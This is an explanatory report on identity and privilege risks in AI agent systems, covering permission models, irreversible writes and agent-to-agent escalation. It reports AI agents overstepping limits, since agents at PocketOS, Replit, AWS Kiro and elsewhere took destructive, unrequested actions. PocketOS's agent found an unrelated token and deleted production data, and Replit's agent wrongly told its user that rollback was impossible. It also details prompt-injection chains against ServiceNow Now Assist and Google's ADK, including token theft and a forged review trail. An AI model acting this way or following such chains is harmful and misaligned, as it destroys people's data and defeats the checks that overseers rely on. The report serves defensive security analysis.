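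The risk is greater if the server forwards the token unchanged to the calendar service. That service receives a valid token from a known server, so it may treat the request as the server's own or treat the caller as already checked. In either case the caller goes unchecked, because the server has left that check to the calendar service. The calendar service's log may also attribute the request to the wrong party, which would mislead later investigators. The rule for servers is to refuse any token that names a different recipient and to obtain a separate token for calls to other services.

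Following both rules does not remove the risk from the server's own permissions. *AI Identity*, a 2026 review of identity standards for agents, notes that MCP has no separate authentication for each tool, so an agent that logs in to a server can use every tool on it. The tools also share the server's privileges. A caller with a harmless task can therefore get a tool to do something sensitive, and an attacker who takes over the server gains the permissions of all its tools. The review calls this "privilege concentration". It is the same problem as in the first arrangement, where the agent has a broad account of its own, except that the server now holds the broad permissions.

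### OWASP's category

The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, released in December 2025, lists these failures as "Identity and Privilege Abuse" (ASI03) (OWASP, 2025). OWASP is an online community under a nonprofit foundation that publishes free advice on software security, including widely used lists of the ten most serious risks in a field.

The category rests on a mismatch: companies designed their identity systems for people, while agents receive, store and pass on authority in ways that those systems do not track. Identity and privilege abuse means exploiting that mismatch to gain access, take over privileges or carry out unauthorized actions. In its catalogue of AI risks, LatticeFlow AI restates the category in these terms and lists five forms of it:

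- Unscoped privilege inheritance occurs when an agent hands a task to another agent together with all of its access, although the task needs only part.
- In memory-based credential retention, an agent keeps a credential after a session ends. If an administrator used the agent first, the next user may get the benefit of the administrator's login.
- Cross-agent trust exploitation relies on an agent that accepts a request merely because another agent sent it.
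- Authorization drift happens when a system checks a permission at the start of a task and the agent acts on that result later. An employee may have lost the permission in the meantime.
- Synthetic identity injection means adding a fake agent that others will trust. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* gives the example of one registered as "Admin Helper".

Shorter summaries shift the emphasis. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the project leaders' launch announcement (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), mentions only leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes agents that "unintentionally reuse, escalate, or leak inherited credentials or access". TechRepublic's wording also covers an agent that runs with its builder's connections, even when nobody has leaked anything.

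ASI03 is thus much wider than the confused deputy, and it overlaps with other entries on the list. The applicant who plants an instruction in a letter to the HR director changes the agent's goal, which is ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack". He also uses her privileges, which is ASI03. Such overlap is common in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, where 350 of the 451 records that fall within the list's subject (78%) have more than one OWASP code. The registry assigns ASI03 to any record in which somebody abuses delegation, credentials, authorization, identity or inherited privileges. A count of ASI03 records would therefore be a poor measure of how often confused deputies occur, and the registry warns against reading its codes as estimates of real-world risk.

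Separating threats that OWASP groups together helps in designing a defence. *Delegation Without Trust* distinguishes between an agent misusing authority it already has and an agent acquiring more because of planted text, for example by requesting a token with a wider scope. Its other two categories are token theft and the takeover of a sub-agent with too much access. Running the agent as the user would not prevent any of the four.

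### Is running as the user enough?

There is still a good argument for stopping at the second arrangement, where the agent runs as the employee. A company has already decided what each employee may do, and managers, auditors and databases all work from those decisions, so nobody has to maintain a second set of permissions. The agent can do only what the employee could do by hand, so a user with few rights gains no extra access by going through it.

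An agent may deserve less trust than the person it works for. An employee's permissions reflect what the company knows about that employee, who has a contract, understands the job and would probably ignore instructions a stranger had written in a job application. An agent might follow those instructions, so permissions that are reasonable for an HR director can be excessive for an agent acting on her behalf.

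An employee's permissions also cover the whole job, while an agent usually needs only a small part of them. Auth0, which sells login and access management, gives the example of a vice president of finance who asks an agent to check today's meetings. If the agent gets all of the vice president's permissions on the service, it can read every email, change the calendar and open every document in the drive. Restricting the agent to a calendar tool does not fully solve this, because the tool may still log in with a token for the whole account. In that case, only the tool's own code prevents access to the email.

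*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that each agent have an identity distinct from its user's, with permissions that fit the task. The user's permissions need not drop out of the decision. A system can require that *both* the user and the agent have a permission before it allows an action:

allowed = P_user ∩ P_agent

Here P_user is the set of things the user may do, P_agent is the set of things the company has approved for the agent, and ∩ keeps only what appears in both. Suppose the company approves the pay-and-leave agent to read all records and change leave dates. When the intern uses it, she can see only her own record, because P_user contains nothing else. The HR director can use it to read every record and change leave dates, but not to change a salary, although she is allowed to do that herself.

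The applicant's planted instruction is now less dangerous, but it could still make the agent read every salary in the director's name. Adding the task as a further condition closes that gap:

allowed = P_user ∩ P_agent ∩ P_task

Summarising a job application requires only reading that application. The salaries and leave dates are not in P_task, so the model cannot reach them even if it follows the instruction.

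Deciding which permissions belong in P_task is the hard part. A person or program has to set it before the agent reads outside text, because text planted by an attacker could otherwise influence the choice. If P_task is too narrow, the agent fails halfway through, and users will press for wider permissions. Some tasks also need the same permissions an attacker wants. An agent that answers the director's email must be able to read her messages and send replies, which is enough to forward a confidential message to a stranger.

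A scheduled agent runs with no user present, so P_user has no obvious value. The company could use the permissions of whoever set the schedule, but then the agent again runs with its builder's permissions, every night, even if the builder has forgotten about it. Otherwise the agent needs permissions of its own, and only P_agent and P_task limit what it can do.

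## Writes that take effect without approval

An agent that stays within its permissions can still do lasting damage if those permissions let it write. A read leaves the system unchanged, so if the pay-and-leave agent looks up the wrong employee's leave dates, it can then look up the right ones. If it changes the wrong employee's dates, everyone who uses the calendar sees the wrong dates until somebody notices and corrects them. Repeating a write can also do harm. For example, an agent that retries a refund may pay the customer twice.

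Other systems act on what an agent writes. Suppose an agent enters a wrong delivery address in a customer record, and an hour later the warehouse software ships a parcel there. Restoring the old address doesn't bring back the parcel. Writes that change permissions are especially dangerous, because one can make many others possible. In the ServiceNow demonstration, a new account with the administrator role was enough to give access to the whole system. Deleting that account later would not undo what its owner had done with it.

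Reads can also lead to irreversible harm, because a salary can't be made private again once a stranger has seen it. But the stranger usually sees it through a write, such as a ticket reply.

### How hard a write is to undo

| Kind of write | Examples | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | An email draft; a changed record whose old version the system keeps | One more action by the user |
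| Costly to reverse | A sent email; a refund to the wrong customer | Corrections, and the cooperation of other people |
| Irreversible | A deleted volume (a virtual disk) with no copy elsewhere | Nothing will do it |

The same operation can fall into different rows on different systems, or even on one system. Until April 2026, Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, gave customers 48 hours to cancel when they deleted a volume from its web dashboard. When a script or an agent deleted a volume through the API, the interface for other software, the deletion was immediate and irreversible.

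A grace period also helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. If a scheduled agent deletes an archive that people open once a quarter, a 48-hour grace period will probably end before anyone notices.

Some software sorts writes automatically. Prisma, which makes database management tools, labels every planned change to a database's structure as additive, widening, data or destructive. Adding a column for phone numbers, for example, is additive. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, points out that other programs can read the label, so a company's review process can use it to pick out destructive changes. But the label describes only what happens inside the database, so it would not show that a changed address will send a parcel to the wrong house.

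### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. An AI agent deleted the company's database, and *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of how it happened.

On Friday 24 April, the agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran in Cursor, an AI code editor, on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. When the agent found that some credentials did not match, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume on Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. A single API call then deleted the volume, which held PocketOS's production data (the live data its customers depended on) and its backups.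 According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

(Some coverage puts the deletion on Saturday the 25th, when Crane posted his account. His post says it happened the previous afternoon, and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives the 24th.)

The most recent backup PocketOS could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

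When Crane wrote his post, a little over 30 hours after the deletion, his customers were already working again from the old backup, though with large gaps. Press reports such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describe a 30-hour outage, which doesn't quite match his post. The missing three months of data came back on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane.

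Four controls were missing on the day:

1. The token's scope did not match its purpose. PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account.
2. No barrier separated staging from production. The same token worked in both, so an agent testing changes on a copy could delete live data.
3. The API required no confirmation and imposed no delay.
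4. Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so one deletion removed both.

Any one of these would probably have prevented the loss or made it easy to repair. The confirmation is the least certain to have worked, because an agent can answer a prompt as easily as a person can. Madden notes that when a database tool stops with a warning, the error message often includes the option for skipping it, and an agent trying to finish its task will use that option. Crane therefore wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself.

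PocketOS made a mistake of its own by leaving a long-lived token in a file the agent could read. The agent could therefore do anything the token allowed, although nobody had given it the token.

### What Railway changed and what it disputes

Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab responded in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard, and Railway also delays the deletion of backups. It has promised to make clearer how much access each token gives. The delay was still in force in August, when a customer wanted to delete an unused volume. Railway's automated reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) said that nobody, including Railway's staff, could shorten the wait. This inconveniences the customer, but it also means that an agent cannot avoid the delay by asking for an exception.

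Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers can limit what a token can access. Crane writes that they cannot and that every token is "effectively root". Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious, and that the easiest path led to the broadest token.

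They may both be right, because they have different limits in mind. Railway's narrower tokens restrict where they can be used, but Crane also wanted to restrict which operations they allow. Abdelwahab mentions fine-grained permissions only for third-party apps that log in on a user's behalf. A token limited to staging would have protected the production volume. But PocketOS wanted the token for managing domains, and if those domains were in production, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the volume.

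They also disagree about the backups. Crane called Railway's volume backups a copy "in the same blast radius as the original". Abdelwahab replied that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer, and that the deletion only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. The recovery shows that a copy existed, but the copy was little help to Crane on Saturday because he didn't know about it and Railway had not yet told him whether it could recover anything.

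Most of the details come from Crane, who had just lost his data, was consulting lawyers and blamed two suppliers. His post also quotes a public reply from Cooper but later complains that Cooper has not responded publicly. Railway confirms the central facts, however, including the discovered token, its account-wide access and the immediate deletion, and it had little reason to admit them if they were false. Other records add only limited support. For example, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor with an AI-generated summary.

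The weakest evidence is the agent's own explanation, which Crane calls a confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. That may be true, but a language model asked to explain an earlier action produces plausible text from the conversation so far, and an angry user's question makes self-accusation plausible. The explanation quotes a rule against destructive commands, and Crane confirms that the agent had such instructions. The rule as quoted covers commands for Git, a program that tracks versions of code, so it did not literally cover deleting a volume. Crane draws the more useful lesson that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

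### Replit and Kiro

An incident at Replit, a service for building apps with an AI agent, gives a reason to distrust what agents report about their own mistakes. In July 2025, during a code freeze (a period when nobody is supposed to make changes), Replit's agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the service. The agent then told him he could not roll back the deletion, but Fortune (2025) reports he recovered the data anyway. The data was real, although the app was a demonstration, and heise online's *Artificial intelligence* puts his loss at about 100 hours of work.

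The code freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent. Replit used one database for previews, tests and production, so the agent needed write access to live data even to test changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and began separating development databases from production ones. He also announced better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, the separation then became standard for all new apps.

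Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database. But when a user publishes an app, Replit applies any structural changes the agent has made in the development database, including deleted columns and tables, to the production database. A destructive change can therefore still reach live data, though only after the user decides to publish. The protection this gives depends on whether the user reviews the changes first.

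The third case involves Kiro, an AI coding tool made by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the person operating them, with the same permissions. Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but these engineers did not need it.

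In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The event affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon also told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

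The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. In both, the permissions were too broad, and Amazon's rebuttal does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access, which restores the check that the Financial Times reported was missing. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

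A second incident remains in dispute. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident happened in another part of Amazon.

### Would a better model have prevented the harm?

None of these incidents involved an attacker, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have prevented them. They are cases of excess authority rather than confused deputies, because no outsider gained the use of permissions they lacked. An attacker could still exploit the same weakness. For example, someone could have planted text in PocketOS's files to try to direct the agent to the same token.

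Crane expected people to blame the incidents on inadequate models, and pointed out that he had used the best one Anthropic sold, with explicit safety rules. Later models have made similar mistakes. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 emptied a live database on 28 July while repairing a personal project. The agent ran a Prisma command that wipes the database it is given and so needs a disposable one. The agent supplied the address of the production database, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer, who had given the agent production access, later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

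That report comes from a Reddit post, and a single failure does not show that newer models are no safer. Comparing the models' safety would require knowing how many tasks each completed without deleting anything, and those figures are not available for these cases. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish any rates either. In March 2026, after outages on its retail site, an internal Amazon briefing noted a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes. The company then required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for such changes, according to The Decoder. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* adds that, by Amazon's account, only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and faulty AI-generated code was not the root cause.

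The opposing explanation is that anyone with the token could have done the same damage, and Railway's own forum provides good evidence for it. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgres volume lost* deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the same API and losing production data. The post does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and did not mention disaster backups. This exchange makes it hard to accept Railway's later description of the API call as a "legacy" route.

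The agent's behaviour contributed to the deletion. Anyone with the token could have deleted the volume, but that matters only if someone was likely to do so. A script for managing domains would have used the same token every day for years without touching a volume. A human engineer might have deleted the volume, but would have been less likely to search unrelated files for a token to do it with. Abdelwahab, who has every reason to blame the customer for the token's breadth, also writes that agents have a looser connection between what someone asks and what they do. Amazon's description of the AI's involvement as "a coincidence" therefore seems too strong for a case in which the tool chose the destructive step.

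A rough formula separates the two contributions:

expected permanent losses = N × p × q

N is the number of tasks, p is the chance that the agent attempts a destructive write nobody wanted, and q is the chance that such an attempt succeeds and nobody can undo it. In an invented example, a company runs 10,000 tasks a year, p is one in 5,000 and q is 1, so it expects two permanent losses a year. A model that makes such attempts a tenth as often reduces this to 0.2, or one loss every five years. Keeping the old model but lowering q to 0.01, with narrower tokens and separate backups, reduces it to 0.02. Improving the model alone may not reduce losses, because a company that trusts its new model may give it ten times as many tasks.

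The company also has much more control over q. It can check whether a token can delete a volume, but it can only estimate how often a model will try. p and q are not fully independent, since a more capable model may be better at finding a forgotten token. At PocketOS, the agent did harm partly because it was good at getting past an obstacle.

Narrow permissions are harder to apply when the task requires dangerous access. The developer using Opus 5 wanted the agent to repair a database's structure, which it could not have done with a read-only credential. The usual solution is to work on a copy, but the copy has to be completely separate from the original. In September, TechRadar's *'I broke something'* described a coding agent that was told to leave a developer's original files alone and work on copies. The test folder contained 614 links to the originals. When the agent cleaned up the folder,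 it followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the stored history the developer could have used to restore them. The only public source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

Madden would prefer to take the database credentials away from the agent. Prisma plans a service that takes an agent's request for a change, makes a backup, and then carries out the change itself. Prisma has announced the service only for its own database product, Prisma Postgres, so the proposal is partly an advertisement. The service could not have helped the developer using Opus 5, whose database was with another provider, Supabase. A similar service there would probably have stopped the deletion if the developer had not left the production credentials where the agent could find them.

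## How one agent sets off a more privileged agent

Taking a credential away from an agent achieves little if the agent can get another agent to use it. An agent that lacks a permission can send a request to one that has it, post a comment that starts the other agent, or launch a new agent to do the task. The receiving side usually checks who sent the request but not where it began.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, treats this as a confused deputy problem between agents. It can happen only where the system lets agents hand work to each other and the receiving agent treats the request as already approved. Language models tend to do this because developers don't generally train them to question the authority behind an instruction. Similarly, a hotel caretaker who would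 turn a stranger away might open a room because the receptionist phoned down, even though she was only repeating what the stranger had told her.

A more privileged agent may accept a forged message from a compromised agent as legitimate, according to *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026). An agent can also forward a false claim of authority even if nobody has altered its standing instructions. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, demonstrated attacks along such chains of agents on systems linked to organizations including Google, JPMorgan Chase and the US federal government. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), the receiving agent in these attacks carries out a command that the system might have rejected if the attacker had sent it directly. The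 service at the end of the chain can't catch the problem either because, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, it authenticates only the agent that calls it.

### Effective authority as reachability

A company can estimate how far an outsider's influence might extend by drawing a map. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can trigger the second. The effective authority available through agent a is then

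E(a) = ⋃ P(b), taken over every agent b that a can reach

P(b) is the set of permissions that agent b has, and ⋃ combines those sets. Agent a reaches b if the arrows lead from a to b in any number of steps, and every agent reaches itself. Anyone who can write something that a reads may be able to use any permission in E(a).

Take the support, HR and release agents from the shared-account example, and suppose the company has since given each its own account. The support agent has four permissions (two reads and two writes), the release agent has five and the HR agent has three. The company then adds two arrows:

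- Support → release, so that the support agent can get a broken web page fixed when a customer reports it.
- Release → HR, so that the release agent can check who is on leave before it schedules a release.

| Who writes the text | Agents reached | Permissions without arrows | Permissions with arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, in a ticket | Support, release, HR | 4 | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| Contractor, in the source code | Release, HR | 5 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
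| Employee, in a leave request | HR | 3 | 3 |

The customer now effectively has authority over salaries, although the HR agent never reads a ticket and nobody connected support to HR. Each arrow came from a sensible decision, quite possibly by a different manager. The direction of the arrows matters, because an employee who plants text in a leave request gains nothing from them.

Each step meets Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy if the requesting agent is treated as the user. The release agent doesn't have permission to read salaries, but the HR agent does and acts on the request.

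The arrows also undo much of the benefit of separate accounts. Without arrows, the three agents had 12 flows between reads and writes. Suppose that an agent can now include data in a request but gets no answer. The support agent's 2 reads can then end up in any of the 6 writes, the release agent's 2 reads in 4, and the HR agent's 2 reads in 1:

2 × 6 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 22

If the agents also send answers back, a salary can pass from the HR agent through the release agent to a ticket reply. Data from every read can then reach every write, which makes 36 read-write pairs, the same as on the shared account.

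If the company also lets the HR agent notify the support agent about absences, that one extra arrow completes a loop, and all three writers in the table reach all 12 permissions. Among n agents there are n(n − 1) possible arrows, which is 6 for three agents and 90 for ten, so a company with many agents needs a program to check them. Reid and colleagues warn that a customer or supplier who uses an agent to communicate with the company adds a point to the map that the company cannot control.

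E(a) is an upper limit, and restricting the form of requests can lower it. If the release agent can send the HR agent only a week number and gets back only a list of names, the arrow gives access to that list but not to salaries. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed forms instead of free text mainly to prevent misunderstandings between agents, but a fixed form also limits what a manipulated agent can ask for.

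The models may also refuse. Suppose each of the three agents follows planted text half the time, independently of the others. A malicious ticket then has a 0.5³, or 12.5%, chance of reaching the HR agent's permissions. But if the attacker can send 20 tickets, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.875²⁰, or about 93%. Assuming independence also probably understates the risk, because agents built on the same model share its blind spots, and the later agents in the chain receive the request from another agent rather than from an outsider.

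### Recruitment in ServiceNow's Now Assist

ServiceNow's AI agents, which it sells under the name Now Assist, can find and recruit one another when a task is too much for one of them. AppOmni tested how an attacker could exploit this, and The Hacker News reported the results in November 2025. The agents don't need to belong to a common workflow. Three conditions are enough, and ServiceNow's default settings met all of them:

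- The underlying language model supports agent discovery. Both of the models that customers could choose at the time did.
- The agents are on the same team. ServiceNow groups agents automatically when a company deploys them to the same chat assistant, often without the company realising.
- The agents are "discoverable", as every agent is by default when somebody publishes it.

When an agent needs help, a background component called the Orchestrator searches the team for the most suitable agent. A team of ten discoverable agents could therefore have all 90 possible links from one agent to another, even if nobody configured any of them.

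Aaron Costello, who also found the ServiceNow impersonation flaw, ran the test for AppOmni. He deployed several of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent read support tickets and summarised them. Another could read, create and update records in a large group of tables. Costello then created a user with few privileges, who could file tickets but not read other people's, and the test went as follows:

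1. The user filed a ticket with planted text in its description.
2. The administrator had the first agent process the ticket.
3. The planted text redirected the work to a second ticket, which the user had no permission to read. With the help of the more powerful agent, Now Assist copied the contents of that ticket into the user's own.
4. The user opened his own ticket and read them.

ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and, on a system with outgoing email, to send the contents of records outside.

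Now Assist agents run with the permissions of whoever starts the interaction, unless the company configures them differently. Every step in the test therefore passed its access check, because the administrator could read the restricted ticket and edit the other one. This is a case of an unauthorized author, since only the person who wrote the planted text lacked permission. The recruited agent had no more permissions than the first, as both ran as the administrator, but it had better tools. For agents that run this way, the formula becomes

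E(a) = P_user ∩ ⋃ T(b)

where T(b) is what the tools of agent b can do, and P_user is what the person who starts the interaction may do. If a clerk who could not read the restricted ticket had started the agent, the copying would have failed. Reserving the channel for administrators thus made the attack more powerful. It controlled who could start the agents, but anyone who could file a ticket could still write what the agents read, and the agents now always ran with an administrator's permissions.

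ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. Costello partly agrees, saying the problem "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. ServiceNow has a point, because customers can change those settings and the agents used only permissions that the administrator had. But customers did not choose the defaults, and Costello writes that most users, and even administrators, don't know that the components behind recruitment exist, which makes it hard for them to knowingly accept the risk.

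Costello's main recommendation is *supervised execution*, in which a tool waits for the user to review each action. He writes that the attack works only when tools run fully autonomously. Under supervision, the administrator in the test, who had asked about one ticket, would have seen a request to copy another ticket into it and could have refused. Review helps more here than in the impersonation case, where the impostor confirmed the writes. But the administrator still has to notice that something is wrong, and AppOmni doesn't report how often administrators do. A system property, off by default, can also cancel the protection. If a company turns it on, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all of its tools autonomously, including those marked as supervised.

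AppOmni also advises companies to put agents with different jobs in separate teams, so that fewer agents can recruit one another. A ticket-reading agent then cannot recruit a record-editing agent on another team, even if the administrator approves everything without looking. Planted text could still misdirect agents on the ticket-reading agent's own team. AppOmni's third suggestion is to monitor agents for actions that depart from their original task.

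### A maintainers' gate in Google's ADK repository

Now Assist was built to let one agent set off another. Pillar Security, a security firm, found an apparently unintended link of this kind between agents in a Google project. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how agents worked in the public repository of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python, a toolkit for building agents. The repository is on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. Anyone can open an "issue" there to report a problem, or a "pull request" to propose a change to the code, but only the project's maintainers can merge a change. GitHub can also run automated jobs, called workflows, when someone posts something.

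Some of the ADK workflows contained agents. A triage agent sorted pull requests from the public and could view, label and comment on them. More powerful agents, based on Google's Gemini models, answered requests and reviewed code. These started only when a trusted person, such as a project member or collaborator, called them in a comment.

The triage agent posted through adk-bot, an ordinary user account with collaborator status, so its comments satisfied the gate. An outsider who could influence what the triage agent wrote could therefore make it call one of the powerful agents. *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (The Hacker News, 2026) attributes the problem to a gate that checked who had posted the command, but not whether an outsider had manipulated the trusted account.

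Each part looks reasonable on its own. A triage agent has to comment, maintainers need a convenient way to start a review, and a project may well trust its own bot. The path from the first agent to the second becomes visible only when someone compares what the first agent can post, and under which account, with what starts the second. A diagram of the intended workflow would not show this path, so a company that wants a complete map has to make that comparison for every pair of agents.

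#### The forged review trail

The powerful agents' token let them write to issues and pull requests but not change the code. Write access to issues includes editing other people's comments, and write access to pull requests includes submitting and dismissing reviews, so these permissions were stronger than Lisichkin first thought. The agents were supposed to reach GitHub only through a restricted set of tools, but their configuration left other tools available, and Lisichkin could use those to take the token and do everything it allowed.

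An attacker could have used the token to forge a review history for a pull request containing malicious code. The page would falsely show a maintainer asking for an automated review, the bot finding no problems and approving the change, and a label marking it as approved. A maintainer who trusted the record might then have merged the code, which would have reached developers who use the ADK to build their own agents.

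Much of the evidence comes from a replica of the set-up that Lisichkin built, with one of his own accounts in place of adk-bot. There he showed that the triage agent could start the more powerful one, although the model ignored the text he planted in his first attempts. He also used his own accounts to demonstrate the forged trail. In the real repository, another researcher had already made the triage agent post text that the researcher chose, and the automated reviewer had approved changes to a pull request in normal use. These observations support individual steps in the chain, but nobody is known to have run the whole chain on Google's repository.

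#### The second workflow

Lisichkin reported the problem to Google on 2 June 2026. Three days later he reported another, in workflows that Google had just added and that used Antigravity, its coding agent. One workflow analysed new issues from the public and posted comments as adk-bot. The other wrote code to fix an issue and opened a pull request after a trusted person asked for this in a comment. Again, the first workflow could post the comment that started the second.

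This time the privileged job held a long-lived token for adk-bot, a Google API key and a credential for a Google Cloud service account. A filter limited the commands the agent could run but did not check the files the agent wrote. Pillar used this gap to run its own code and extract the bot's token. The Hacker News asked Pillar about the environment used for the demonstration but had not received an answer when it published its article.

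It is also unclear how much access the stolen credentials would have given. Lisichkin concedes that the scopes of the bot's token are not public and that nothing shows it could write directly to the main copy of the code, though his timeline calls the token "broadly scoped". Google told him that the service account had access to Vertex AI, among other things, in a project used only for managing GitHub. It also said that code must pass an internal import and review step before it enters the codebase.

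A Google patch dated 9 June deleted three workflows, including the two that Lisichkin had reported on 5 June. Google explained in the accompanying note that the workflows processed untrusted content with broad repository credentials. The Hacker News checked the repository on 4 August and found none of the three. The flaw was in the automation around the code, not in the ADK package, so developers who had installed the package were not exposed.

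Google paid no reward for the first report. Its panel reasoned that a maintainer still had to merge the malicious pull request, and that the reward program does not cover software supply-chain attacks that also require deceiving a person. Google did give Lisichkin an honourable mention and strengthened the repository's protections. The panel had not decided on the second report when he published on 3 August.

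Google is right that the merge is a real barrier, and Lisichkin credits human review and similar safeguards with protecting the repository. But the forged trail falsifies information that a maintainer may rely on when deciding whether to merge. A maintainer who looks for an approval and a green label is less likely to spot the problem than one who reads the code line by line. Even if the maintainer rejects the merge, an outsider has already passed a check that was meant to stop outsiders. To strengthen that check, Pillar recommends a separate identity for each bot, narrower tokens and tools, and a start signal that untrusted text cannot produce.

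### Was this the first case in production?

Pillar calls its discovery the "first practical, real-world case of agent-to-agent exploitation" in a production system, but the mechanism was not new. AppOmni's results on a commercial product had appeared nine months earlier, and in January *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* described a laboratory demonstration in which an untrusted agent manipulated a smart-lock agent. Three weeks before Pillar published, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reported that one compromised agent on Google's AI platform could take over every other agent in its project, though that attack started from a permission to edit, not from text that a member of the public could write.

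Unlike the agents in AppOmni's case, the vulnerable agents in the ADK case were ones Google was running for its own work. Costello tested agents he had deployed himself, so he showed what ServiceNow's defaults allow, not that a particular company was exposed. The evidence does not show that anyone exploited the agents at Google. Pillar demonstrated the first hand-off in a replica, and The Hacker News reports no evidence of a real attack. Lisichkin sent Google a log of other people's injection attempts in the repository, but it is not known whether any of them targeted a second agent. Pillar's finding may be the first published example of a live deployment with a path from one agent to a more privileged one.

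The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, also goes further than the evidence by classifying the case as an incident, meaning that harm occurred. The entry's AI-generated explanation treats the demonstrated attack paths as harm, but nobody is known to have suffered any, so the "hazard" category would fit better.

Mohiuddin's attacks have prompted a similar argument over whether they are new. He calls them "protocol pivoting", while Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers them essentially a form of prompt injection. Vervier's description fits how the text gets in, but a company that relied on it alone might try only to make the first agent harder to fool. That would leave the first agent's connection to the second in place, so the next successful injection could still reach the second agent.

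### Launching a sub-agent

Some systems let an agent create new agents during a task. Reid and colleagues describe a variant of the confused deputy in which an agent that lacks a permission configures and launches another agent that has it, then delegates the forbidden action to it. A map of existing agents would not show the second agent, because it doesn't exist until the first one launches it. E(a) must therefore include the permissions of every agent that a could create.

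Suppose the HR agent can read salaries but not change them. It can also launch helpers and choose each one's role from a list that includes "payroll editor". The HR agent can then have any salaries changed by launching a helper with that role, so the restriction on its own account does little to protect them.

The remedy is to require that

P(child) ⊆ P(parent)

so that a launched agent never has a permission its parent lacks. E(a) then stays the same however many helpers the agent launches, and however many helpers those launch in turn. The rule also has to cover triggers. If the child can start the release agent and the parent can't, the child adds an arrow, and the parent's effective authority grows even though the child's own permissions are narrow.

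A sub-agent can make an attack easier even if it has the same permissions as the main agent. Agent software gives different weight to text from different sources, so an instruction from the user outranks one found in a file. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) studies how text can move up this ranking in coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. When the main agent reads a file written by an attacker and delegates a task from it to a sub-agent, the sub-agent receives the task as though it came from the user. The sub-agent therefore gives the attacker's text more weight than the main agent did.

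The same paper finds that text can rise further, to the level of system instructions, if the main agent installs a custom type of sub-agent. Even without a sub-agent, text can rise in level through scheduled tasks, long-term goals and "skills" (saved instructions for particular jobs). A rule that compares only permissions would allow all of this.

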